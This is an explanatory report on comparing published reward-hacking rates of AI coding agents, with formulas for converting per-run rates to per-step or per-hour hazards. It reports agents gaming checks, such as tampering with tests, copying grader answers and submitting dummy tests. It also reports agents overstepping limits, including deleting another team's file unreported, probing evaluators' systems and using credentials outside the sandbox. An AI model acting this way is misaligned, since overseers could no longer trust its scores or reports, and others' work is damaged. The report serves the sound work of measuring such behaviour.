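# Normalizing reported reward-hacking rates of frontier coding agents by task length

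## Reward hacking by coding agents and why run length matters

A coding agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, read and edit files, and do programming work with little human help. Developers and outside evaluators test these agents on suites of programming tasks, usually graded by a program. An agent can sometimes earn a good grade without doing the work, for instance by altering the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many just call it cheating. They usually report the percentage of attempts in which it happens. But an attempt may last a few minutes or most of a day, and the percentage alone doesn't show how long the attempts were. A rate per step or per hour of work would be easier to compare across models, though calculating one correctly takes more than a single division.

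### The agent loop and the test score

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The software around the model, known as a harness or scaffold, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final message.

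Codex can make hundreds of tool calls in a single job, and the prompt grows with each one. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Late in a long job, the model may therefore be working from a condensed record of what it did earlier. This is one reason not to assume that eight hours of agent work are equivalent to 48 ten-minute jobs.

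Evaluations grade coding agents mostly by running tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that software suits this approach because one can check directly whether the code runs and the tests pass. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used suite built from real bug reports in public Python projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. Often the agent can see some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built to study cheating, gave each agent a folder with a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent could read, edit and run all four. A human programmer would want the same feedback, but it also shows the agent how its work will be graded.

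The tests only approximate what the evaluator wants. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the example of an evaluator who wants the agent to fix a particular bug but whose scoring program checks only that the unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) pass. Passing the tests usually means the bug is fixed, and reward hacking happens in the cases where it doesn't.

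### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the task's designer did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding outputs that score well, where developers have long had to watch for solutions that earn the reward without achieving the intended goal. The same loopholes appear in evaluations of finished models. The definition depends on the designer's intent, and CAISI's *Background* explicitly sets aside whether the model understood that it was breaking the rules. Similarly, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceit. This approach is sensible for counting cases, because it is much easier to establish that a model changed a test file than why it did so.

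Three forms come up again and again in coding work.

Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected answers for known tests without solving the general problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole software systems. One agent that was supposed to build a compiler instead submitted a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs.

Grader tampering means changing or fooling the tests or the scoring code. For example, Python's standard testing tool, pytest, automatically loads a file called conftest.py if it finds one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can submit its own version of this file that changes failing results to passing ones as pytest reports them, without fixing the program.

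Solution retrieval means finding and copying an existing answer when the task was to derive one. Suites like SWE-bench use bugs that have already been fixed, and the fix may still be on the web or in the project's version history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain shows a run in which Composer 2.5, a model made by Jain's own company, Cursor, found the fix in that history and applied it directly. Jain acknowledges that this might be good practice in ordinary work, and notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses whatever a codebase contains. Retrieving the fix counts as reward hacking only when the score is supposed to measure the ability to work it out.

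Other evaluators categorize these behaviors differently. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's findings in 2025, group them into "solution contamination", which matches solution retrieval, and "grader gaming", which covers special-casing, tampering and some behavior that is neither. In one CAISI security test, for example, an agent was supposed to exploit a specific flaw in a server, but GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this. Gabor and colleagues found milder cases, in which programs handled small inputs properly but returned a fixed guess for large ones. They classed these as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, since a partial method may be an honest best effort. An evaluator who counted them as reward hacking would report a higher rate for the same agent.

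### Tasks, runs, steps and events

A *task* is a single problem with given inputs and a criterion for success. A *run* is one agent's attempt at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic calls this a trial, and the UK institute calls it a trajectory. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators often give the same agent the same task several times, so a suite of forty tasks may produce several hundred runs. A *step* is one action by the agent, usually one tool call. An *event* is one instance of reward hacking under the definition used in the report being discussed.

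A case from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes all four. The task was to search a 50-megabyte server log for entries matching certain conditions and write their identifiers to a file. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file meant for the grader that already held the correct identifiers, and copied them into its answer. The hack took two steps and counts as one solution-retrieval event.

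The shortcut used about a quarter of the steps, so run length depends partly on whether the agent cheated. This makes it hard to use length as a neutral measure.

Events also need to be distinguished from runs, because one run can contain several events. AISI observed models trying more than one way of cheating within a single run, and Thaman records every category of exploit that a run triggers. A per-run rate is the share of runs with at least one detected event, so it counts a run with several events only once. An event can also be a failed attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI caught several models editing the test files, which had no effect on their scores because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. Some reports count failed attempts like these, while others count only the hacks that earned a pass.

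### How a language model reads the transcripts

Finding events requires reading the transcript, the log of a run, which contains the task instruction, the model's commentary, its tool calls and their results. Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, especially as runs get longer, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss behavior this infrequent. Evaluators therefore use a second language model, often called a judge or monitor, to read the transcripts.

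CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes one such system. The judge receives the transcript, the run's score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric that lists the kinds of cheating known to be possible on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. For each category that applies, it returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models do this independently, and CAISI counts a detection when their average confidence is 5 or more. People then read those messages and decide whether the judges were right. While developing the tool, CAISI's staff preferred judges that flagged too much, because a reviewer can discard a false alarm but never sees a case the judge missed. The staff saved their verdicts to test later versions against.

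Detection methods differ in ways that affect the count. Jain's judge was not told whether a run had passed, whereas CAISI gave its judges the score because they had struggled to determine it from the transcript. AISI's monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, and a per-step rate would ideally use action labels. Human checks also vary. Thaman, whose detector applied fixed rules to the logs without using a language model, read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Only reading unflagged runs can reveal cases the detector missed.

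### The same 2% over ten minutes and over eight hours

Suppose two evaluators each test an agent on 1,000 runs, and each finds cheating in 20 of them. Both publish a rate of 2%. The agents look equally honest. Now suppose that every run in the first suite lasts ten minutes and every run in the second lasts eight hours. (Both lengths are assumptions for the sake of the example.)

| | Suite A | Suite B |
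|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with cheating | 20 | 20 |
| Length of each run (assumed) | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Total agent time | about 167 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Runs with cheating per 100 agent hours | 12 | 0.25 |

The agent in suite A cheated about once every 8 hours and 20 minutes of work, and the one in suite B about once every 400 hours. The hourly rates differ by a factor of 48, which is the ratio of the run lengths.

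The gap matters most to someone who plans to give both agents the same long job. If the first agent had an independent 2% chance of cheating in every ten minutes of work, about 62% of its eight-hour runs would include cheating, compared with 2% of the second agent's.

The per-hour comparison assumes that more time means more chances to cheat. This is sometimes true, as when an agent hits a new obstacle every half hour and each one gives it another opportunity to cheat. But an agent might instead face a single opening per task, such as a visible test file, and either exploit it early or not at all. Run length would then hardly matter. The two agents would be about equally likely to cheat when given the chance, and the per-hour rate would make the agent in suite B look better only because its tasks took longer.

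Some evidence suggests that agents reward hack more when building larger programs. Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests of single features and held back a second set of tests that combined those features. They measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates, which widened sharply as the programs got larger. This is a good reason to worry about long jobs, but it doesn't give a rate per hour, because the gap is a difference in scores rather than a count of events, and lines of code don't measure time.

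### Who publishes the rates, and who wants them per hour

Several kinds of organization now publish figures on cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, discussed the rate it detected in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during pre-release testing. AISI publishes the share of runs in its cybersecurity tests in which a model tried to cheat, and CAISI the share of its logs in which cheating produced a successful solution. Among developers, Anthropic reports how often its models hack coding problems that have no honest solution, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the model card for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often a model went beyond its authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. Academic benchmarks also provide figures, including *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which alters coding tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating. *The State of Reward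 Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gathers many of these results.

Readers want a common unit partly so that they can compare models. Nobody runs every model on every suite, and even within one suite the work can vary enormously: METR's tasks take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. Cheating also distorts the comparison of abilities, since a model that exploits a loophole can outscore one that respects the intent of the task. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated length of task the model could complete half the time came to about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with it counted as success. (Those hours measure how long the tasks take a skilled person, which is a different thing from how long the agent runs.)

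The other use is to judge runs longer than those tested. A company that leaves an agent working overnight wants to know how likely the agent is to doctor a test report during the run, and it can't learn that directly from a rate measured on ten-minute exercises. The question is more pressing at scale. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions rather than benchmarks by the research group Transluce, argues that even a low rate per session adds up to many incidents when agents write so much of the world's code.

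For either purpose, the reader needs to know how long the runs lasted, and a published time limit gives only the maximum. Thaman stopped every run at 15 minutes, for example, but an agent that copied the answer in two tool calls may have finished in well under a minute.

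## What the published rates count, and out of what total

Anyone converting a rate needs to know how long the runs were, which events the evaluator counted, and what total the evaluator divided them by. Published rates differ in the last two, sometimes within one report. The benchmark SWE-Marathon yields five correct rates from the same 1,300 runs: 0%, 10.2%, 13.8%, 50% and 75%.

### Attempted, submitted and rewarded hacks

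*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 20 very large programming tasks, such as writing a C compiler or rebuilding Kubernetes (a system for managing software across many servers) in a different programming language. Each task would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. The team ran 13 pairings of a model with a harness five times each on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs.

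A language-model judge then read each run's log, submitted files and grader output, and gave the run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more means the agent took at least one action that looks like an exploit, such as probing the grading program or reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means the agent left a deliberate bypass of the grader in the work it submitted. By these criteria, 179 runs (13.8%) contained at least an attempt, and 132 of those (10.2% of all runs) ended with a submitted bypass. No run earned credit for a bypass. In the other 47 of the 179 runs, the agent tried or explored a shortcut but didn't submit a clear bypass.

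Counting submissions instead of attempts can change how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted a bypass in 9 of its 100 runs (9%) and Kimi K2.6 in 17 of 200 (8.5%), so Opus looks slightly worse by that measure. But Opus submitted a bypass in only one run (1%), while Kimi did so in 11 (5.5%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted a bypass in 57 of its 200 runs and submitted one in 52 of those 57.

The zero for rewarded hacks reflects the grader more than the agents. In the Kubernetes task, a solution had to pass at least 3,000 tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded after about 25 steps that it couldn't do the task honestly, and submitted a build script that emptied the existing test files and added 3,005 dummy tests. The grader had extra checks for such tampering, so the run scored zero. A weaker grader might have counted the same submission as a success, raising the rewarded rate without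 any change in the agent's behavior.

AISI also counts attempts. Its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated in those results without being caught. AISI could therefore have reported a rate near zero by counting only successful, undetected cheating. CAISI counts only cheating that produced a successful solution. This is the right count for measuring how much cheating inflates a benchmark score, but it misses an agent that often tries to cheat and fails.

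The count of submitted bypasses is probably the most useful of these for someone who leaves an agent to work overnight. An ordinary user doesn't have SWE-Marathon's defenses, so a bypass that its grader caught might well get past that user. An attempt the agent abandoned is less of a problem, at least if it did no damage.

### Narrow and wide definitions

Evaluators also disagree about which actions to count. Jain used a narrow definition in Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, published in June 2026. The judge checked only for solution retrieval, so it would not have counted an agent that special-cased the tests without looking anything up.

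AISI's definition is wider, covering any action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that an agent takes as a shortcut to the goal. The tasks are cybersecurity exercises in which the model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The rules allow the model to attack that system, but attacking the machine the model itself runs on counts as cheating, as does searching the internet for a solution.

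The institute published its results in July 2026 as a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the percentages:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives a total of 475 runs per model. The percentages are consistent with this total, since 60, 54, 43 and 37 runs out of 475 round to the other four.

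A per-run rate gives every counted run the same weight. AISI describes a model working on a task that was unsolvable because AISI staff had misconfigured it. The model wrote code and ran it on an external internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. That run adds one to the count, and so does a run in which the model searches for a published solution.

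GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also in SWE-Marathon, so their rates can be compared under both definitions. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat 1.25 times as often as Opus 4.7. In SWE-Marathon, the ratio was 5.7 for attempts (28.5% against 5%) and 52 for submitted bypasses (26% against 0.5%), though the 52 rests on a single Opus run and could easily have been 25 or 100. The attempt ratios, 1.25 and 5.7, are too far apart for a simple conversion factor to work between the two sets of tests. The tasks and harnesses differed as well as the definitions, and these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

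Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, uses the widest definition here. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, its reward-hacking benchmark, which covers 20 models, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent freed the space in a way nobody intended, so the case arguably fits the usual definition of reward hacking. But it involved no special-casing, grader tampering or solution retrieval, so an evaluator looking for those three would have marked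 the run as clean.

The rates on this benchmark run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A wide definition evidently doesn't always produce a high rate. Under Jain's narrow definition, the rate was 57% for a single form of solution retrieval, on tasks whose answers were on the public web.

Anthropic reported a related figure in November 2026 that is easy to confuse with these. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which an agent is supposed to stay. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These figures count how often an agent crosses a limit on access. An agent may do this to cheat on a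 task, in which case AISI would count it too. But it can also cross the limit without gaining any score, and most reward hacking in coding work doesn't require crossing one. In SWE-Marathon, for example, all 179 runs with an apparent exploit stayed on the machine provided for the task, so a measure of sandbox crossing would probably have recorded none of them. Averaging the 3.1% with a reward-hacking rate would therefore make no sense, nor would reading the fall from 39% as a fall in special-casing.

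### Runs, successes and scores in Cursor's audit

A published rate depends as much on the total it is divided by as on the event it counts. Evaluators divide by runs, tasks, successes, failures or scenarios, while Transluce, which studied real use, divides by sessions. Cursor's audit shows how much the rate for one model and one behavior can change with the choice of total.

Jain's auditor examined 731 runs of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another suite of already fixed bugs. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the project's version history. Jain also reports that 63% of the *successful* runs had retrieved the fix. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell 14.1 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%.

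The 57% and the 9% are both shares of all runs, so the share of runs with any retrieval is between 57% and 66%. It is 57% if every run that mined the history also found the fix online, and 66% if no run used both methods.

The 63% is a share of successful runs only. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, which Jain doesn't state, then about 637 runs succeeded, and about 401 of those (63%) retrieved a fix. Those 401 are 55% of all 731 runs. Between 57% and 66% of all runs retrieved a fix, whether or not they passed, so between 16 and 82 runs would have retrieved one and still failed. Only about 94 runs failed in total, so the lower end seems more likely, which would mean that the two methods often occurred in the same run.

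Dividing hacks by successes makes it hard to compare how often models of different ability hack. If two agents each pass 50 of 1,000 runs by hacking, they hack equally often. But if the stronger agent passes 800 runs in total and the weaker one 100, hacks make up about 6% of the first agent's successes and half of the second's. The share of successes that are hacks helps in judging how far to trust a score. To compare how often agents hack, one has to multiply that share by the success rate first, as in the calculation above.

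The 14.1 points are the difference between two scores, not a share of a total. They are much smaller than the 55% because an agent that retrieves an answer may also have been able to work it out. Sealing the environment lowered Opus's score to 73.0%. The score would have fallen to about 32% if Opus had been unable to fix on its own any of the bugs it solved by retrieval. Assuming that it would still have succeeded wherever it hadn't used retrieval, Opus could fix on its own about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had looked up.

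That estimate is rough. The sealed environment let the agent download only software packages, so it also blocked documentation that an honest programmer would use, and some of the lost points may come from this. On the other hand, a model may remember a fix from its training data, which sealing the environment doesn't prevent.

A score gap also depends on both how often an agent retrieves answers and how much it needs them. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, lost 20.7 points on the same suite, more than Opus 4.8 Max did. It may have retrieved fixes more often, but it was also the weaker model in the sealed environment, at 54.0%, and would have lost more points even if the two had retrieved equally often. Opus 4.6 is a clearer case. Its score fell by less than one point, and Jain concludes that newer models hack far more than older ones. This seems a reasonable inference for the two Opus models,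 because an older model that relied heavily on retrieved fixes should have lost more points without them. Still, neither Cursor's score gap nor the one in SpecBench provides a count of events to divide by hours.

Jain reports that hacking attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Jain also notes that Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later version history, which contains the fixes. The 9% for history mining therefore reflects a loophole that newer copies should not have.

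Some reports divide by failures instead. Desai and colleagues separately analyzed why agents had failed, and attributed 81 of 526 failures (15.4%) to reward hacking. This rate is hardly comparable to their 13.8%. The failure analysis covered only 10 of the 20 tasks. Of 746 failed runs, they excluded 141 in which the software crashed before the agent did anything and 79 in which the evidence was unclear. If a run showed signs of both cheating and another problem, they attributed the failure to reward hacking. The main set of 1,300 runs contains only 650 on any ten tasks, fewer than the 746 failures, so the analysis must have included runs from elsewhere.

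The share of failures due to reward hacking also depends on how often an agent fails for other reasons. For GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, reward hacking accounted for 24 of 42 failures, or 57%. The model submitted a bypass in 26% of all its runs in the main set, so its per-run rate was less than half that share.

### Tasks with at least one hack

The 75% and 50% for SWE-Marathon are shares of tasks. Of the 20 tasks, 15 had at least one run with an attempted hack, and 10 had at least one run with a submitted bypass. These shares are much higher than the per-run rates because each task had 65 runs, and one run with an attempt or bypass was enough to count the task.

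There is a standard formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that a run contains an event, and *k* the number of runs. The chance that a given run is clean is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *k* are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent hacks 5% of runs and each task is run ten times, the chance that all ten runs are clean is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one hack is about 40%. An evaluator could truthfully report that the agent hacked 5% of runs or that it hacked 40% of tasks. With 65 runs per task, the second figure would be 96%. The same formula gave the 62% for eight-hour runs in the earlier example, with 48 ten-minute stretches of work in place of the runs.

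Independence means that the result of one run carries no information about the others. The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every run. Both assumptions are doubtful for repeated runs of one task, because the agent finds the same files, tests and loophole each time. In an extreme case, one task in twenty has a loophole that the agent exploits every time, and the other nineteen have none. The per-run rate is then 5%, and the share of tasks with a hack is still 5% after ten runs of each task. If such differences between tasks are the only departure from the formula, the true share lies between the per-run rate and the formula's result, here between 5% and 40%.

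SWE-Marathon's counts show how far off the formula can be. With a per-run rate of 10.2% and 65 runs per task, it predicts a submitted bypass in 99.9% of tasks, or effectively all 20, but only 10 tasks had one. It also predicts attempts in all 20 tasks, but only 15 had them.

Giving each model its own rate instead of averaging over models hardly changes the prediction, even though GPT-5.5 submitted bypasses in 26% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in only 0.5%. GPT-5.5 alone had ten runs on each task, and at 26% it would submit no bypass on a given task only about one time in twenty. The tasks themselves must therefore differ in how often they lead to bypasses. Desai and colleagues found attempts concentrated in tasks that ask the agent to reproduce an existing piece of software. In their failure analysis, they attributed to reward hacking 25 of the 61 failures on a task that involved building a programming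 tool for Java, and none of the 61 failures on a task about matching protein networks.

Estimating a per-run rate from a per-task rate is riskier still. If a report gave only the share of tasks with a submitted bypass, 10 of 20, and the 65 runs per task, solving the formula for *p* would give a per-run rate of 1.1%. The actual rate was 10.2%, more than nine times as high. Any per-run rate derived from only a per-task figure is therefore a guess, and probably a low one if the evaluator ran each task many times.

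### Averages over scenarios

Gray Swan defines its rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times. Faisal also writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% "of scenarios", which can't be meant literally because 62.8% of 25 scenarios is 15.7, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be 0.2.

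The distinction matters because scenarios are repeated. If Claude Opus 5.5, which has a rate of 4.1%, had an independent 4.1% chance of cheating in each run, it would cheat at least once in five runs about 19% of the time. A table that counted scenarios with any cheating could therefore show a figure several times higher than the one Gray Swan publishes.

The number of bad runs behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate probably can't be recovered from the percentage. Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats each make 125 runs, and one bad run in 125 is exactly 0.8%. But if every model had just those 125 runs, all the rates would be multiples of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Opus 5.5's 4.1% are not. Most likely some scenarios have several variants, which would make the total larger than 125.

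When scenarios have different numbers of runs, the average of their rates can also differ from the per-run rate. Suppose an agent cheats in one of five runs in the first scenario and in none of 15 in the second. The rate over all 20 runs is 5%, but the average of the two scenario rates, 20% and 0%, is 10%. Averaging over scenarios is reasonable because it stops a scenario with many variants from dominating the result. But calculating a rate per hour requires the number of events and the total hours of all the runs, and an average of percentages provides neither.

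The averages are also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's average of 4.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same average, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is only just outside the interval. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences in the ranking shouldn't carry much weight.

### Runs with a known opportunity to hack

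All of these totals may include runs in which the agent had no realistic way to cheat. Such runs lower the rate whether or not the agent would have cheated given the chance. In SWE-Marathon, the rate across the ten tasks with a submitted bypass is 132 out of 650 runs, or 20%, double the overall rate. But selecting those tasks after the fact exaggerates the rate, because it excludes any task with a loophole that no agent exploited.

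Planting the loopholes in advance avoids this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a well-known suite of command-line and coding tasks by adding loopholes whose use a program can detect. Every run of such a task has at least one known loophole, and detecting its use doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the log. The resulting rate is the chance that an agent exploits a loophole of this kind when one exists. Predicting how often the agent would cheat in ordinary work also requires knowing how common such loopholes are there.

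Anthropic has used two other measures in its system cards, the reports on testing and safety that it publishes with new models. One relies on hidden tests. The agent writes code to pass visible tests, and evaluators then run tests that it never saw. Code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may be special-casing, or it may contain an honest mistake that the visible tests missed. A failed hidden test is therefore weaker evidence of reward hacking than an edited test file, and it helps to have a person or a second model read the code.

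The other measure uses impossible tasks, as ImpossibleBench does, which makes hacks easy to recognize. But the total then includes only tasks where the one honest course is to stop and report the problem. An agent that hacks half of the impossible tasks may hack hardly any of the possible ones. If 2% of a company's tasks were impossible (an assumed figure), hacking half of them would add only one percentage point to the agent's overall per-run rate. Applying the 50% rate to all of the company's tasks would greatly overestimate the problem.

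### The rates side by side

Desai and colleagues give the most detail about run length. Their time limits range from 2 to 10 hours depending on the task, and they report a median of 2,347 steps. These figures don't show how long the agents that cheated had been working. Attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest runs of the same task, so the runs with hacks were probably shorter than average. In three cases the team describes in detail, the agents turned decisively to cheating at about steps 25, 513 and 1,505.

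The table leaves out Cursor's 14.1-point fall, which isn't an event rate, and Anthropic's sandbox figures, which count something other than reward hacking.

| Source | Event | Total | Rate | Run length given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Agent copied a fix found online | 731 runs | 57% | No |
| Jain | Agent extracted the fix from version history | 731 runs | 9% | No |
| Jain | Agent passed after retrieving the fix | Successful runs | 63% | No |
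| Desai and colleagues | At least an attempted hack | 1,300 runs | 13.8% | Limits of 2–10 hours; median steps |
| Desai and colleagues | Submitted bypass | 1,300 runs | 10.2% | As above |
| Desai and colleagues | Rewarded bypass | 1,300 runs | 0% | As above |
| Desai and colleagues | At least one run with an attempt | 20 tasks, 65 runs each | 75% | As above |
| Desai and colleagues | At least one run with a submitted bypass | 20 tasks, 65 runs each | 50% | As above |
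| Desai and colleagues | Failure attributed to reward hacking | 526 analyzed failures | 15.4% | Not for this subset |
| AISI | Attempted shortcut outside the scope or rules | 475 runs per model | 7.8% to 14.1% | No |
| Gray Swan | Cheating under a wide definition | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% | Not with the headline rates |

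## From a rate per run to a rate per step or per hour

Converting a per-run rate to a rate per step or per hour requires the run length, which most of the sources in the table don't give. Some of the lengths below are therefore assumptions, marked as such. The calculation starts from the runs in which no hack occurred.

### The chance of a clean run

Suppose an agent that hasn't yet hacked has the same small chance *h* of doing so at every step. Statisticians call *h* the hazard. As with repeated runs of one task, the chance of getting through *n* steps cleanly is

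(1 − *h*)^*n*

With a hazard of 1% per step, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one hack. Adding 1% for each step would give 100%, which is too high because it counts runs with several hacks more than once.

The per-run rate *p* is the share of runs that don't stay clean, so 1 − *p* equals (1 − *h*)^*n*. Solving for *h* gives

*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

Hours need a slightly different version, because time doesn't come in natural steps. Let λ be the hazard per hour, and cut a run of *T* hours into *m* equal slices. If the slices are short, the chance of a first hack in each is about λ*T*/*m*, and the chance that the whole run stays clean is about (1 − λ*T*/*m*)^*m*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. Setting it equal to 1 − *p* and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

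λ = −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

In the other direction, *p* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*).

λ is a rate, so unlike *h* it can be larger than 1. A hazard of 3 per hour means the agent works for 20 minutes, on average, before its first hack. When the hazard per step is small, the two formulas give nearly the same answer if *n* replaces *T*.

Health researchers use the same pair of equations. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a plan for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, uses them to convert published relapse and survival rates into probabilities for its model.

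### AISI's counts, with assumed run lengths

AISI's monitor flagged GPT-5.4 in 67 of 475 runs, so *p* is 0.141 and the hazard summed over a whole run, −ln(1 − *p*), is 0.152. The summed hazard equals the average number of hacks per run if the agent kept hacking at the same rate after the first hack. It is slightly higher than *p* because some runs would then contain two or more hacks.

AISI doesn't give the number of steps in these runs. If they averaged 100 steps, and all were close to that length, the hazard would be 0.00152 per step, or one first hack in about 660 steps of clean work. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower per-run rate, 12.6%. Suppose that its runs averaged only 60 steps:

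| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 67 of 475 (14.1%) | about 60 of 475 (12.6%) |
| Hazard per run, −ln(1 − *p*) | 0.152 | 0.135 |
| Steps per run (assumed) | 100 | 60 |
| Hazard per step | 0.00152 | 0.00225 |

Sol now looks worse, with a hazard per step about 48% higher than GPT-5.4's. A smaller gap in length would also reverse the order. If GPT-5.4's runs average 100 steps, Sol ranks worse per step if its runs average fewer than 89.

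The real lengths could just as well widen Sol's lead. The per-run ranking is also uncertain, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven runs in 475.

### When plain division is close enough

Many readers will simply divide *p* by the length. For low rates this does little harm, as the following per-run rates from earlier in the report show:

| Per-run rate *p* | −ln(1 − *p*) | Error from using *p* instead |
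|---|---|---|
| 2% (the two invented suites) | 0.020 | 1% too low |
| 14.1% (GPT-5.4, AISI) | 0.152 | 7% too low |
| 26% (GPT-5.5, submitted bypasses in SWE-Marathon) | 0.301 | 14% too low |
| 57% (Opus 4.8 Max, fixes copied from the web) | 0.844 | 32% too low |

The percentage error is about half of *p*, and somewhat more at high rates. For rates below 10%, the error is about 5% at most, and uncertainty about the run lengths will usually matter far more. Above 20% or so, the logarithm is worth using.

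The length is known exactly in one set of experiments. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play text-based games with access to a simulated file system, where they had planted shortcuts such as a hidden file containing the solution. In the main comparison, each model played three games in a row and kept its memory between them. The sequence counted as hacked if the model used a shortcut in any game. Grok 4.1 Fast hacked 56.3% of its sequences when the shortcut was a hidden solution.

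The formula gives 24.1% per game, which reproduces the 56.3% rate for three-game sequences. Dividing 56.3% by three gives 18.8%, which is too low, because a model with that chance of hacking in each game would hack only 46% of its three-game sequences.

Even with the number of games known, the 24.1% is correct only if the hazard is constant, meaning that a model that hasn't hacked yet is as likely to do so in the third game as in the first. *Rates & Probabilities*, a set of teaching notes on health modeling, warns that these simple conversions don't apply when the hazard changes over time. The formulas also require runs of equal length and a detector that catches every event. AISI and Desai et al. both describe their rates as lower bounds because their detectors may miss cases, so a rate per step calculated from them is also a lower bound.

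### Runs of unequal length

Agents' runs are rarely equal in length, and using the average length can give the wrong hazard even if the true hazard never changes. Suppose half of an agent's runs last one hour, half last 19 hours, and the hazard is always 0.05 per hour. About 4.9% of the short runs and 61.3% of the long ones will contain a hack, for a per-run rate of 33.1%. The mean length is ten hours, so the formula gives −ln(1 − 0.331)/10, or 0.040 per hour, which is a fifth too low.

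The error arises because a run counts only once, however long it is. A 19-hour run is only about 12.6 times as likely to contain a hack as a one-hour run. If all the runs had lasted ten hours, 39.3% would have contained a hack.

The remedy is to count hours instead of averaging them. Exposure is the total time during which an event could have occurred and been counted. For first hacks, a run contributes the time until its first hack, or its full length if it stays clean. With 1,000 runs, the example works out roughly as follows:

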